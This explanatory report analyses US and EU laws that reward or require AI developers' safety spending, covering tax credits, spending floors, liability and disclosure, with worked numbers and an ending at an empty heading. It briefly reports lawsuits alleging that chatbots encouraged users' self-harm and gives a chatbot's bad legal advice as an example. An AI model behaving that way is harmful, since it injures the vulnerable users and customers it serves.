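# Laws that reward or require safety spending by AI developers

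## Why AI developers may spend too little on safety, and the tools law has

Companies that build artificial intelligence largely decide for themselves how much to spend on making it safe. Legislators in the United States and the European Union have proposed or passed laws that would raise that amount. Some would pay part of a company's safety costs or require a minimum level of spending. Some work through the courts, by making companies pay for harm their systems cause or by shielding companies that can show they took care. Others require companies to publish what they do about safety and, sometimes, to let outsiders check it.

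Safety spending is the money, staff time or computing power that a developer devotes to finding, preventing or limiting harm from its AI systems. It includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, studying how the model arrives at its answers, and building filters against misuse. Laws differ in what they count as safety spending, and the differences matter a good deal. Many of these laws target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Statutes usually identify them by revenue, research budget or compute, which is the computing power used to train, test or run a model. The harms at issue range from a chatbot's bad legal advice to mass casualties or very large damage. The risk of harm at that upper end is called catastrophic risk, and each statute sets its own threshold for it.

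### Who pays for an accident

The economic case for a law starts from externalities, which are harms or benefits of a company's choices that fall on others and so do not enter the company's own accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies have less reason to pay for precautions when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, and that many of the people AI systems may hurt are third parties. For example, when a system produces intimate images of real people without their consent, the victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not part of the developer's cost of building the system.

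Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on extra testing and safeguards that would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. This would reduce expected harm by 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million, which is twice what the work costs, so the work is worth doing for society. But suppose the developer would bear only 20 percent of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, and the rest would fall on people it would never have to compensate. Its own expected gain would then be only $20 million, and a company that looks only at profit would not spend the $50 million.

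Publishing safety research widens the gap between society's gain and the developer's. If the $50 million produced a technique that the developer published, and one rival with the same risk adopted it, society's gain would double to $200 million while the developer's stayed at $20 million. The developer would also have paid to improve a competitor's product.

Safety testing also takes time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that holds back a model for more tests risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The delay can easily cost more than the tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on the company's stock-market filing. That is roughly $1.3 billion a week. If a postponed release cost the company 4 percent of one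 week's sales, the loss would match the whole $50 million programme.

Developers' conduct suggests that they feel this pressure. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, graded nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It reported that four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approach danger thresholds. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. thezvi likewise infers from Anthropic's filing that the company wants the industry to slow down together and will not slow down alone.

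A company also cannot pay for damage greater than its assets. If the developer in the example were liable for the full $10 billion but had only $4 billion, it could lose no more than $4 billion. The cut in risk would then be worth $40 million to it, so it would again decline to spend $50 million. The richest developers could easily pay for $10 billion in damage. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that by mid-2026 Anthropic held roughly $132 billion in cash and investments it could quickly turn into cash. But that would cover only about 13 percent of $1 trillion in damage. The owners could lose more than the cash, since bankruptcy would also take the value of their shares, but this would not fully compensate the victims.

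Market and legal pressures make developers bear some of the harm their models cause, which is why the developer in the example bears 20 percent of it and not zero. Businesses that put a model in front of their own clients suffer when it misbehaves, so they will pay more for one that behaves well. Muppidi and Hirsch note that Anthropic lists product liability and reputational harm among the risks in its filing. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides.

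Insurance can also encourage safety spending if insurers charge careful developers less, because a remote risk then affects what developers pay each year. This only works if insurers are willing to cover the risk. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, which cites The Wall Street Journal, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident could cause damages too large for it to insure. Private pressure therefore seems strongest for frequent, traceable harms of moderate size and weakest for rare, enormous ones.

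A tax credit reduces the tax a developer owes by a percentage of its qualifying spending. A credit of 25 percent, the rate in one proposal, would cut the net cost of the $50 million programme to $37.5 million. The developer would still gain only $20 million from the programme, so it would not fund it. If the developer bore 60 percent of the harm, it would gain $60 million and would fund the programme without a subsidy.

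| Situation | Developer's net cost | Developer's expected gain | Does it spend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new law, developer bears 20% of the harm | $50m | $20m | No |
| 25% credit, bears 20% | $37.5m | $20m | No |
| No credit, bears 60% | $50m | $60m | Yes |
| 25% credit, bears 40% | $37.5m | $40m | Yes |
| No credit, bears 100% but has only $4bn | $50m | $40m | No |

The credit lowers the share of harm a developer must bear for the programme to pay for itself, from 50 percent to 37.5 percent, so it changes the decision of any developer whose share falls between those figures. It does not change the decision of a developer that bears less than 37.5 percent. If a developer bears more than 50 percent, the government pays $12.5 million for work the company would have done anyway. To change the decision of the developer that bears 20 percent, the credit would have to exceed 60 percent.

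### Five tools

A subsidy lowers the price of safety work, and its form matters as much as its stated rate. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, sketches a rule that would let a company deduct an additional 50 percent of a safety researcher's salary from its taxable income. At the United States federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, that is worth 10.5 cents per dollar of salary, less than half as much as a 25 percent tax credit. The post's author came to think the idea had more problems than benefits. A subsidy requires no proof that anyone caused harm, and companies have little reason to oppose it. Its persistent weakness is that a company can reclassify existing work to qualify and do no new safety work.

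A spending floor is a legal minimum for safety spending, set as a share of a larger budget, which in a California plan would be research spending. It applies however much of the harm the developer bears, so it would make the company spend the $50 million in every row of the table, but it would not ensure that the money was spent well. If the company met the rule with a programme that cut the risk from 2 percent to 1.9 percent, society would get $10 million of benefit from $50 million of spending. Relabelling is a greater danger than with a credit, because a company that falls short of a floor breaks the law, whereas one that fails to qualify for a credit only goes without it.

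Liability addresses the cause of the gap by making developers bear a larger share of the harm. Legislators can impose a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and let the state or the victims sue a company that breaches it. They can also make the company pay whether or not it was careless. The government does not have to decide which safety work is worthwhile, because the company has a financial reason to find out. But deterrence depends on whether a plaintiff can trace the harm to a particular system and whether the defendant can pay, and both are most doubtful for the largest accidents.

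Legislators can also reward safety work with a safe harbour, a rule that reduces or removes legal liability for a company that meets stated conditions. Suppose that a developer must bear 60 percent of the harm, but only 20 percent if it carries out the $50 million programme. If it does nothing, its expected bill is $120 million, which is 60 percent of a 2 percent chance of losing $10 billion. If it complies, it pays $50 million plus an expected $20 million in liability. This gives the developer a strong reason to comply, though victims recover less after an accident. The safe harbour improves safety only if its conditions require work that reduces the risk. If $5 million of paperwork that leaves the risk at 2 percent also qualifies, the developer's expected total falls to $45 million and it will choose the paperwork.

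Disclosure rules require a developer to publish its safety plans, test results, incidents or budgets. In an audit, an outsider checks them. Publication changes none of the figures in the table unless somebody reacts. Customers may switch suppliers, an insurer may raise its price, or a court may treat a broken promise as evidence of carelessness, and any of these raises the developer's share of the harm. Disclosure costs little money and commits the government to little. Without an audit, however, it rewards companies for describing safety work well, even if they do the work badly.

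### What a market model adds

The example leaves out the companies that build products on a developer's model. Most people use frontier models through such products, and the companies selling them have their own reasons to care about accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this supply chain, in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The paper uses the example of travel agencies that answer customers with a chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but it may give a customer unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking and damage the agency's reputation.

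The game has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to pay for.
4. The firms choose how much to produce and compete for customers.

Safety training means more data, and a firm's cost per unit of output falls as the data accumulate:

cost = a + b / N^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the size of the safety penalty, *N* is the effective amount of safety data and *β* measures how quickly training reduces accidents. The provider's data help every firm, though they count for less than a firm's own because they fit its business less closely. A firm goes on buying data until the next unit costs as much as it saves, which gives a target:

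N = (β·b·A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

*A* measures how sensitive the firm's profit is to its unit cost, and *λ* is the price of a unit of data. If the provider has already supplied that much safety, the firm adds none.

Tsoy finds that competition among the downstream firms generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, which raises its own profit but is mostly a transfer within the industry. With five firms, products halfway to being interchangeable and *β* set to 1, his formulas imply about 53 percent more safety than would maximise industry profit, but about 3 percent less than would maximise what he calls market welfare, which is industry profit plus consumers' benefit from the products. When the products are closer substitutes, the firms exceed the welfare-maximising level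 too.

More competition does not necessarily make AI safer, because more rivals also mean thinner profits for each firm, and a firm with less profit at stake invests less in safety. Total investment can therefore fall as competition grows, even while it stays above the industry's optimum. The favorable result for downstream firms also does not extend to the provider, which is the frontier developer's position. The provider's safety work benefits every downstream firm, but it bargains with each separately and captures only part of what the work is worth to them. The firms might be willing to pay jointly for a safer model, but the bargaining gives them no way to do it. The provider may therefore underinvest, for much the same reason as the developer that publishes its research.

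Tsoy compares audits that enforce a minimum level of safety, fines for accidents, and subsidies, all of which can raise safety investment. Audits and fines need no subsidy budget, but they reduce profits, and rules that are too strict may lead firms to give up the technology or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, at public expense. Subsidising firms raises total safety investment if they do some safety work themselves, but if they leave it all to the provider, the subsidy must go to the provider.

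In the target formula with *β* at 1, a subsidy that cuts the price of safety data by 25 percent raises a firm's target by about 15 percent, and so does a fine that raises the penalty *b* by a third. If a firm does all of its own safety work, every $100 it used to spend becomes about $115 under the subsidy. The government pays about $29 of that, but only $15 is additional spending. The same 25 percent subsidy led to no extra safety work in the worked example because the developer there had to choose between a whole programme and none, while under the formula a firm can buy a little more or a little less.

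An earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found that weak safety rules can backfire and lower investment. Tsoy does not find this, and he attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler cost function and its lack of downstream competition and bargaining. Results in this literature depend on how researchers model the market.

He makes strong assumptions of his own: that enforcement is perfect, that the firms are identical, and that more safety training never makes the model less useful. The main version also leaves harm to consumers out of market welfare. Most important for frontier developers, he assumes a single provider, so developers cannot race each other, and he excludes catastrophic risk, considering only lower-impact errors that shrink predictably with more data. The model is good evidence that ordinary commercial pressure gives developers some incentive to prevent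 ordinary harms, but it has no bearing on the $10 billion accident.

### What developers actually spend

Nobody can confidently say how large the shortfall is, because developers rarely publish what they spend. The best recent figure comes from Anthropic, whose September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things for the public to track, including how a developer divides its compute. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. Anthropic described this figure as conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

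That figure covers one week at one company and relies on the company's own classification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the dates as 13 to 20 July. Press accounts disagree about what a companion figure of 12 percent measures. Soni's report describes it as the safety share of the research that AI systems carry out, while EconoTimes describes it as the share of research compute used by AI-run research for any purpose. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators inside the company monitor these numbers, which would help.

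Converting the 6 percent into dollars takes more guesswork. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Six percent of the $5.93 billion would be about $356 million. The true figure could be well above or below this because the two sources may define research compute differently, one week may not represent a half-year, and the calculation leaves out salaries. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic gave no total for safety research in the draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed. In that draft, the company told investors that the returns on its safety investments are unclear, and that safety research competes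 with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

Figures on staff are worse. The Future of Life Institute asked the companies in its index roughly how many full-time technical employees worked on each safety research team. Of the five companies that responded, only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+", and it described that team's job as immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting round a model's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work but not their sizes. Anthropic's total headcount is public, about 5,300 according to thezvi, but the share working on safety can't be calculated without the size of its safety teams.

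The large sums in OpenAI's survey answer are philanthropy by an affiliated foundation, and it would be a mistake to count them as the developer's own safety budget. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has made an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing disease and "AI resilience", and promised in March 2026 to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. Some of the money will support outside testing and research, but it is unclear how much will go to AI safety.

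Others have tried to infer safety effort from what the laboratories publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and used a language model to classify them by title. The safety share of Anthropic's output had fallen markedly, while OpenAI's had risen and Google DeepMind's had risen slightly. The author acknowledges that the method counts a short post and a major paper as equal, and that Anthropic's share could fall simply because its product teams began to publish more. The safety share of publications is a weak proxy for spending, and it would become weaker if a law paid laboratories according to what they published.

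Even a perfect safety budget would leave out some of the cost of safety, such as the cost of delaying a model. Anthropic disclosed in its public filing of 26 October 2026 that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Such a delay may cost a developer more than it spends on safety salaries in a year.

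## A tax credit for safety research

In March 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US technology advocacy group, proposed letting AI developers subtract a quarter of their safety research spending from their federal tax bills. The proposal, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, is only two pages long, so a lot would depend on the details Congress added. The group's main example of commercial pressure crowding out safety research is OpenAI, which promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team and disbanded the team within a year.

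To claim the credit, a developer would have to spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explanation of the plan, Haykel argues that this rule makes the credit reward new work instead of subsidising work already under way.

The developer would also have to publish its findings, with redactions for security. The public would then get some benefit from the research it subsidized even if the developer's own products changed little, and outsiders could judge whether the research was any good. But a developer whose safety technique gives it a commercial advantage may forgo the credit to keep the technique secret.

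A claimant would also need to publish a responsible scaling policy, which explains how a developer will test and protect its models as they become more capable. The group lists seven things the policy must contain, including risk assessment, security protocols, bias mitigation and incident response. Haykel would also require it to state what the developer will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already publish such policies, so the condition would require very little extra from them. It would discourage them from withdrawing the policies, but a developer could probably weaken its promises and keep the credit.

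The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit, which would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. Ten years is generous compared with the existing federal research credit, which Congress created as a temporary measure in 1981. Congress never extended that credit by more than five years at a time and let it lapse more than once before making it permanent in 2015.

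Eight areas of research would qualify:

- AI governance: oversight frameworks and risk management
- AI security: protection against attacks and unauthorised access
- AI safety: robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- Bias and fairness: finding and reducing discriminatory outcomes
- AI alignment: making systems act in line with human values
- Transparency: explaining how models reach their outputs
- Data privacy: methods that protect personal data
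- Human-AI collaboration: how people and AI systems work together

Haykel's version changes "bias and fairness" to "fairness", which he describes as ensuring that all users get comparable benefits. It also requires a developer's policy to include fair treatment of users instead of bias mitigation.

### Which dollars earn the credit

The group's wording allows the 25 percent credit to cover either all of a developer's qualifying spending or only the increase in it. If that spending rises from $200 million to $260 million, the developer gets $65 million under the first reading and $15 million under the second. Haykel's example suggests the first reading, since he applies the 25 percent to all $40 million of qualifying spending by an imaginary developer called Matrix.

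A credit on the whole budget is a poor deal for the government, which would pay $65 million after an increase of only $60 million. Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway. If the developer had already planned to spend $250 million, the credit added $10 million of research and cost $6.50 for each extra dollar. A credit on the increase alone would cost $1.50 for each extra dollar. The whole-budget credit also jumps from nothing to $50 million when a developer raises its spending from $200 million by a single dollar.

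Haykel's example contains a slip that matters more than the choice between the two. He treats 25 percent of Matrix's $40 million research cost, or $10 million, as income exempt from tax. At the corporate rate of 21 percent, that exemption saves Matrix only $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of the cost of the research. A 25 percent credit would cut its tax bill by the full $10 million.

### Eight areas, one total

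The test for an increase applies to total spending across the eight areas. The developer in the example could cut alignment research from $80 million to $60 million, raise spending on everything else from $120 million to $200 million, and still collect the full credit because its total rose from $200 million to $260 million.

A company would have good reason to expand other areas of safety research instead of alignment if those areas cost it less on net. Suppose a dollar of alignment research brings the company 30 cents in lower liability and better products, while a dollar of research on human-AI collaboration brings it 80 cents because that work makes the product easier to use. A 25 percent credit cuts the cost of either to 75 cents. The company will expand its research on human-AI collaboration, which now makes a small profit, but not its alignment research. The credit would have to exceed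 70 percent to make extra alignment research profitable.

A narrower list of eligible research areas could change this if the credit covered the whole budget. If only alignment counted, a developer with $80 million of alignment research would have to increase that research to collect about $20 million, and would do so even though the extra research lost money. With eight eligible areas, it can qualify by adding to whichever one costs it least.

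Some areas cost developers little for other reasons. Companies need to do some privacy and anti-discrimination work to comply with existing law. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that researchers can improve interpretability, the study of how models work internally, without using the largest models, so a developer can expand this work without giving up much scarce compute. Privacy and fairness research may well deserve public money, but a single credit for all eight areas gives the government no control over how companies divide their spending among them. Congress could require an increase in each area separately, though companies would have more reason to argue about which area a project belongs to.

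### What the existing research credit covers

Federal law already subsidises research in two ways. Companies can deduct research costs from their taxable income in the year they spend the money. *Bad breaks*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, puts these deductions at more than $327 billion in 2021, which saved companies $69 billion in tax. Section 41 of the tax code also gives companies a tax credit for research, in addition to the deduction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), the credit will cost the government about $189 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2029.

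To qualify under section 41, research must be technological, must aim at a new or improved product or process, and must proceed by experiment. The credit covers researchers' wages, supplies, rented computer time and part of what a company pays contractors. A company chooses between two formulas:

- The regular credit is 20 percent of spending above a base. The base cannot be less than half of current spending, and nearly all companies hit that limit, so in practice they get 10 percent.
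- The simplified credit is 14 percent of spending above half the average of the previous three years. Spending more now raises that average later, which brings the effective rate down to about 8 percent.

The Congressional Research Service estimates that the average effective rate of the Section 41 research credit is 8.2 percent. The credit pays the same rate for research that makes a model more powerful as for research that makes it safer, so it gives a developer no reason to move money from one to the other. A separate credit for safety research would give it a reason to spend more on safety. Leaving deductions aside, $100 of capability research costs a company about $91.80 after the existing credit. If the same dollar can earn both credits, a further 25 percent credit would lower the cost of $100 of safety research to about $66.80, which is 27 percent less. Americans for Responsible Innovation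 wants its credit to complement the existing incentives but does not specify whether the same dollar could earn both.

A safety credit could also cover work that section 41 excludes. That section excludes research on a product after commercial production begins, which may rule out some studies of how released models behave. It also excludes social science, which probably rules out some work on governance and human-AI collaboration. The existing credit covers rented computer time but not equipment purchases, so a developer that owns its chips gets less from it than one that rents them.

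Under current law, a company that claims the research credit must reduce its deduction for research costs by the amount of the credit. If Congress applied the same rule to a safety credit, a $65 million credit would be worth about $51 million after tax. The other figures here don't include this adjustment.

### The moving base

A credit on only the increase in spending saves the government money, but the incentive is much weaker than the 25 percent rate suggests, because this year's spending becomes the base for next year's credit. Suppose a growing developer spends one extra dollar this year and then returns to its original plan. It earns 25 cents of credit now but loses 25 cents next year, because its base is a dollar higher. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that loss equals 22.7 cents today, so the net gain is about 2.3 cents.

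A permanent increase does no better. A developer that spends an extra dollar every year gets 25 cents in the first year and nothing after that, because its base has caught up. The extra spending has a present value of $11, and 25 cents is again about 2.3 percent of that. With a headline rate *c* and a discount rate *r*, the general formula is:

effective rate = c · r / (1 + r)

The moving base also rewards uneven spending. A developer that spends a steady $200 million a year gets no credit, but if it alternates between $100 million and $300 million, it gets a $50 million credit every second year for the same total spending.

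The American research credit had this defect from the start. The 1981 version also paid 25 percent, on spending above the average of the previous three years, so each extra dollar raised the base by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years. At a 10 percent discount rate, the net gain on each extra dollar was about 4.3 cents. After companies and other critics complained, Congress changed the base in 1989 to a company's ratio of research to sales in 1984–88, multiplied by its average sales over the previous four years. An extra dollar of research then no longer raised the company's future base.

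| 25 percent credit on | Credit when spending rises from $200m to $260m | Net gain from one extra dollar, spent once |
|---|---|---|
| All spending | $65m | 25 cents |
| Increase over last year | $15m | 2.3 cents |
| Increase over the average of the last three years | $15m | 4.3 cents |
| Increase over a fixed $200m | $15m | 25 cents |

The table assumes that the developer spent $200 million in each of the previous three years and that its spending keeps growing. A fixed base gives the full incentive at the lower cost, but it becomes outdated as spending grows. If safety spending grew by 50 percent a year, a base of $200 million would be only 13 percent of the budget after five years, and the government would again be paying the credit on nearly all of the spending. The 1989 formula also became outdated, which is why the minimum base now binds for nearly every company that uses the regular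 credit. In 2006 Congress added the simplified credit, which brought back a moving base, set at half of average research spending over the previous three years. The Congressional Research Service concludes that section 41 is no better at targeting additional research than a flat credit of about 8.2 percent.

### How much research credits add

Economists measure how research responds to a credit with an elasticity, the percentage by which research rises when its cost falls by 1 percent. The Congressional Research Service reports that earlier studies put this at about 1 and recent ones between 2 and 4. It calculates that the section 41 credit lowers the yearly cost of research capital by 8.6 percent, after allowing for the return investors require and how quickly research goes out of date. The credit would therefore raise research spending by between 8.6 and 34.3 percent.

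As a rough estimate, a flat 25 percent credit on the $200 million safety budget would add $50 million of research at an elasticity of 1 and cost the government $62.5 million. At an elasticity of 2, it would add $100 million and cost $75 million. A credit on only the increase over last year's spending, with its net incentive of 2.3 percent, would add only about $4.5 million to $9 million.

These elasticities come from research that companies do for profit, and alignment research may respond less because the company gets so little of the benefit. Wages made up 70 percent of the spending that qualified for the research credit in 2014, so if companies compete for a small pool of safety researchers, a credit could raise their pay without adding much research.

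A 25 percent credit would be reasonable if safety research is worth much more to society than to the company doing it. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the ideal flat credit is 14 percent if research is worth twice as much to society as to the company, 21 percent if it is worth four times as much, and 26.6 percent if it is worth twenty times as much. Research to prevent catastrophes could plausibly be near the top of that range, but nobody has measured its value to society.

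### How much is relabelling

The best evidence on relabelling comes from China. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies InnoCom, a programme that cuts a company's income tax rate to 15 percent if its research spending exceeds a set share of its sales. From 2008 the ordinary rate was 25 percent, and the thresholds were 3 percent of sales for large firms, 4 percent for medium ones and 6 percent for small ones. The paper uses tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011.

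Firms clustered just above the thresholds. Chen and colleagues estimated what the distribution would have looked like without the programme, using firms far enough from the thresholds that the tax cut should not have affected them. By this estimate, the programme raised reported research in 2011 by about 25 percent among large firms near the threshold, 17 percent among medium firms and 10 percent among small ones. Large foreign-owned firms, which had low tax rates before 2008, showed no clustering until the reform took those rates away, which is strong evidence that the tax cut caused the clustering.

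But part of the increase came from relabelling other expenses as research. Chinese companies record research as a type of administrative expense, and at the thresholds their other administrative expenses dropped suddenly. For large firms the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research they needed to report. Using a model of firms' choices, the researchers estimated that 24.2 percent of reported research was relabelled. They acknowledge that some of the drop could reflect a real shift of money into research, or more careful bookkeeping. If an AI developer's reported spending rose from $200 million to $260 million and the same share of the total was relabelled, the relabelled amount would be about $63 million, more than the whole $60 million increase.

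Relabelling could easily be a bigger problem for AI safety research. An auditor can usually tell travel expenses from laboratory work, but training a model to follow instructions is both alignment research and product development. But the United States has only a handful of frontier developers, so the IRS could audit all of them closely. Chen and colleagues find that an ordinary credit works better when relabelling is difficult, while a threshold can add more real research for the money when relabelling is easy, because officials can concentrate their audits on fewer claimants.

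### Developers without profits

A non-refundable credit, which cannot exceed the tax a company owes, is worth little to a developer that is losing money. If the developer has no taxable profit this year, its $65 million credit saves it nothing now. The rules for the research credit would let it carry the unused amount back one year or forward up to 20. If it first owed enough tax to use the credit in five years, the $65 million would be worth about $40 million today at a 10 percent discount rate, and if it never made a profit, the credit would be worthless. Even profitable corporations can generally use these credits to offset only about 75 percent of their tax bill.

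Fast-growing developers are especially likely to be unable to use the credit immediately, because they can deduct their research costs at once and may have no taxable income left. Google and Meta could use it immediately because they have large advertising profits, but a young company training its first frontier model probably could not. Existing law lets some start-ups use research credits against payroll taxes, but only if their receipts are no more than $5 million.

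Haykel suggests that the credit could be refundable, transferable or tradeable for developers operating at a loss. The Treasury pays the unused part of a refundable credit in cash, while a developer can sell a transferable credit to a company that owes tax, probably for somewhat less than its face value. Either would extend the incentive to unprofitable developers, but relabelling would then bring them immediate cash rather than a deduction from a future tax bill.

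### Consumer credits, penalties and recapture

Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, proposed a wider scheme in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), a working paper that the SMU Law Review published as *Racing to Safety* (2026). They argue that AI laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. Anthropic's figure of 6 percent of research compute implies a ratio of about 16 to 1, at the low end of that range. They favour the tax code because it can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, so it does not disadvantage American companies against Chinese ones.

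The working paper's abstract, reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), lists four mechanisms: credits for safety research, credits for buyers of safe AI, escalating tax penalties, and the use of penalty revenue for public safety research. The published article's abstract drops penalties as a separate item and refers instead to recapturing tax benefits from unsafe developers and spending the proceeds on public safety programmes.

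The research credit would cover alignment, interpretability, testing against attacks and training staff in secure design, according to Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the working paper. It is modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for developing treatments for rare diseases. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, points out that drug companies already had plenty of money and that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. He expects a safety credit to have the same effect on where a research director puts the next team or cluster of chips. Regulators have approved hundreds of orphan drugs since the act passed. But the comparison overstates the case for the credit, because the 1983 act also gave approved drugs seven years of market exclusivity, and because a regulator decides whether each drug works, while AI safety research has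 no such test.

The consumer credit would go to people and businesses that buy AI systems certified as safe. Arbel gives the example of a 10 percent tax credit on each token, the unit of text that developers use to price their models. A certified developer could charge about 11 percent more than an uncertified rival, and customers would pay the same after the credit. Such a credit could be far larger than a research credit. Anthropic's sales of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would have earned its customers almost $1.7 billion if every sale had qualified. The credit would also reach foreign developers that sell to Americans, as Arbel says tax breaks for efficient appliances influenced manufacturers abroad. But if the certification test were easy, every large developer would pass it and the government would spend billions on a general subsidy for AI.

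Under recapture, a developer would have to repay its tax benefits if its system later caused a serious safety failure. This is a weak deterrent by itself. A developer that has claimed $65 million and faces a 2 percent chance of an accident has an expected repayment of $1.3 million. Halving the risk would save it an expected $650,000, which is little reason to spend $50 million on a safety programme. Recapture also does not affect developers that never claimed the credit. The tax surcharges in the working paper could be much larger and apply to all developers, but officials would have to show that a developer had taken a preventable risk. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also objects to AI taxes on the grounds that it is difficult to link AI to specific harms and that firms may treat the tax as a fee and carry on as before.

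To guard against safety-washing, the presentation of ordinary or superficial work as safety work, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would have the IRS demand detailed documentation and use industry benchmarks as these develop. They note that the IRS already judges what counts as research for section 41. Narotzki reports that they would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, and refine the categories later, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research in the meantime. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also accept that the IRS may lack the expertise to evaluate claims about AI.

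Arbel adds that developers already have every incentive to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially at a risk to their reputation. This does not really answer the objection, because relabelling requires no elaborate scheme or change in what a company does. A developer that reclassifies $50 million of existing work as safety research under a whole-budget credit gains $12.5 million, however much it already wants to spend on capabilities. Arbel also notes that scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable, which would make this kind of claim hard to refute.

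A credit also leaves a developer free to spend its tax savings on capabilities. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen et al., 2023) uses a theoretical model and finds that subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often be harmful. The model does not test a credit restricted to safety research, but it suggests that the government should consider which developers receive the money as well as how much safety work they report.

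### The credit in Congress

Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted its credit in the 2025 reconciliation package, a tax and spending bill that the Senate could pass by a simple majority and that for a time also included a moratorium on state AI laws. Axios reported that the group was pitching the idea to Republicans, and judged that lawmakers would accept financial incentives more easily because Republicans had almost no interest in new AI regulation. Haykel's argument suited that audience, since he presented research on controlling powerful AI as a matter of national security and warned that the race for technological superiority might otherwise crowd it out.

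The law Congress passed made research cheaper, but the benefit applies equally to safety and capability research. It restored companies' immediate deduction of domestic research costs, which an earlier law had made them spread over five years. The Congressional Research Service calculates that this change, together with the smaller deduction for companies that claim the credit, lowered the cost of research capital by 2.5 percent. In February 2026 the Service listed four credits under section 41, none of them for AI safety: the regular credit, the simplified credit, and credits for university and energy research.

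A separate Senate bill from May 2025 would raise the cap on refundable research credits for new and small businesses from $250,000 to $750,000 by 2035 (BillTrack50, 2025). The bill covers research in general, and the sums would hardly matter to a frontier developer.

Other tax proposals would charge AI companies or their customers. The leading ones are taxes on training compute, tokens and windfall profits, according to the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*. A token tax would raise the price of the purchases Arbel wants to subsidise.

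## A required share of research spending

A tax credit lets developers decide how much safety research to do. In October 2026 Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator in California, announced a bill that would set a legal minimum. His Frontier AI Safety Act would require major AI developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and undergo independent verification, according to *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, a report by the local radio station KALW.

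KALW doesn't give the percentage or define safety research, and it describes the bill both as introduced and as still to come. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that legislators can't propose new bills until they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026, so an October announcement could not have been a formal introduction.

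Becker argues that developers do not always know why their systems behave as they do, and he asks whether people would board a plane that had a 10 percent chance of crashing. That is a reason to do more safety research, but not a reason to set the floor at 10 percent rather than 30. He was hosting a two-day forum where experts discussed what safety research exists and what is missing, so a specific figure may follow. He will probably have to win support for it separately from Governor Gavin Newsom's AI safety plan, released on 18 November, because none of the recommendations that Jefferson Public Radio lists from that plan is a spending floor.

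### The one-third call and OpenAI's 20 percent

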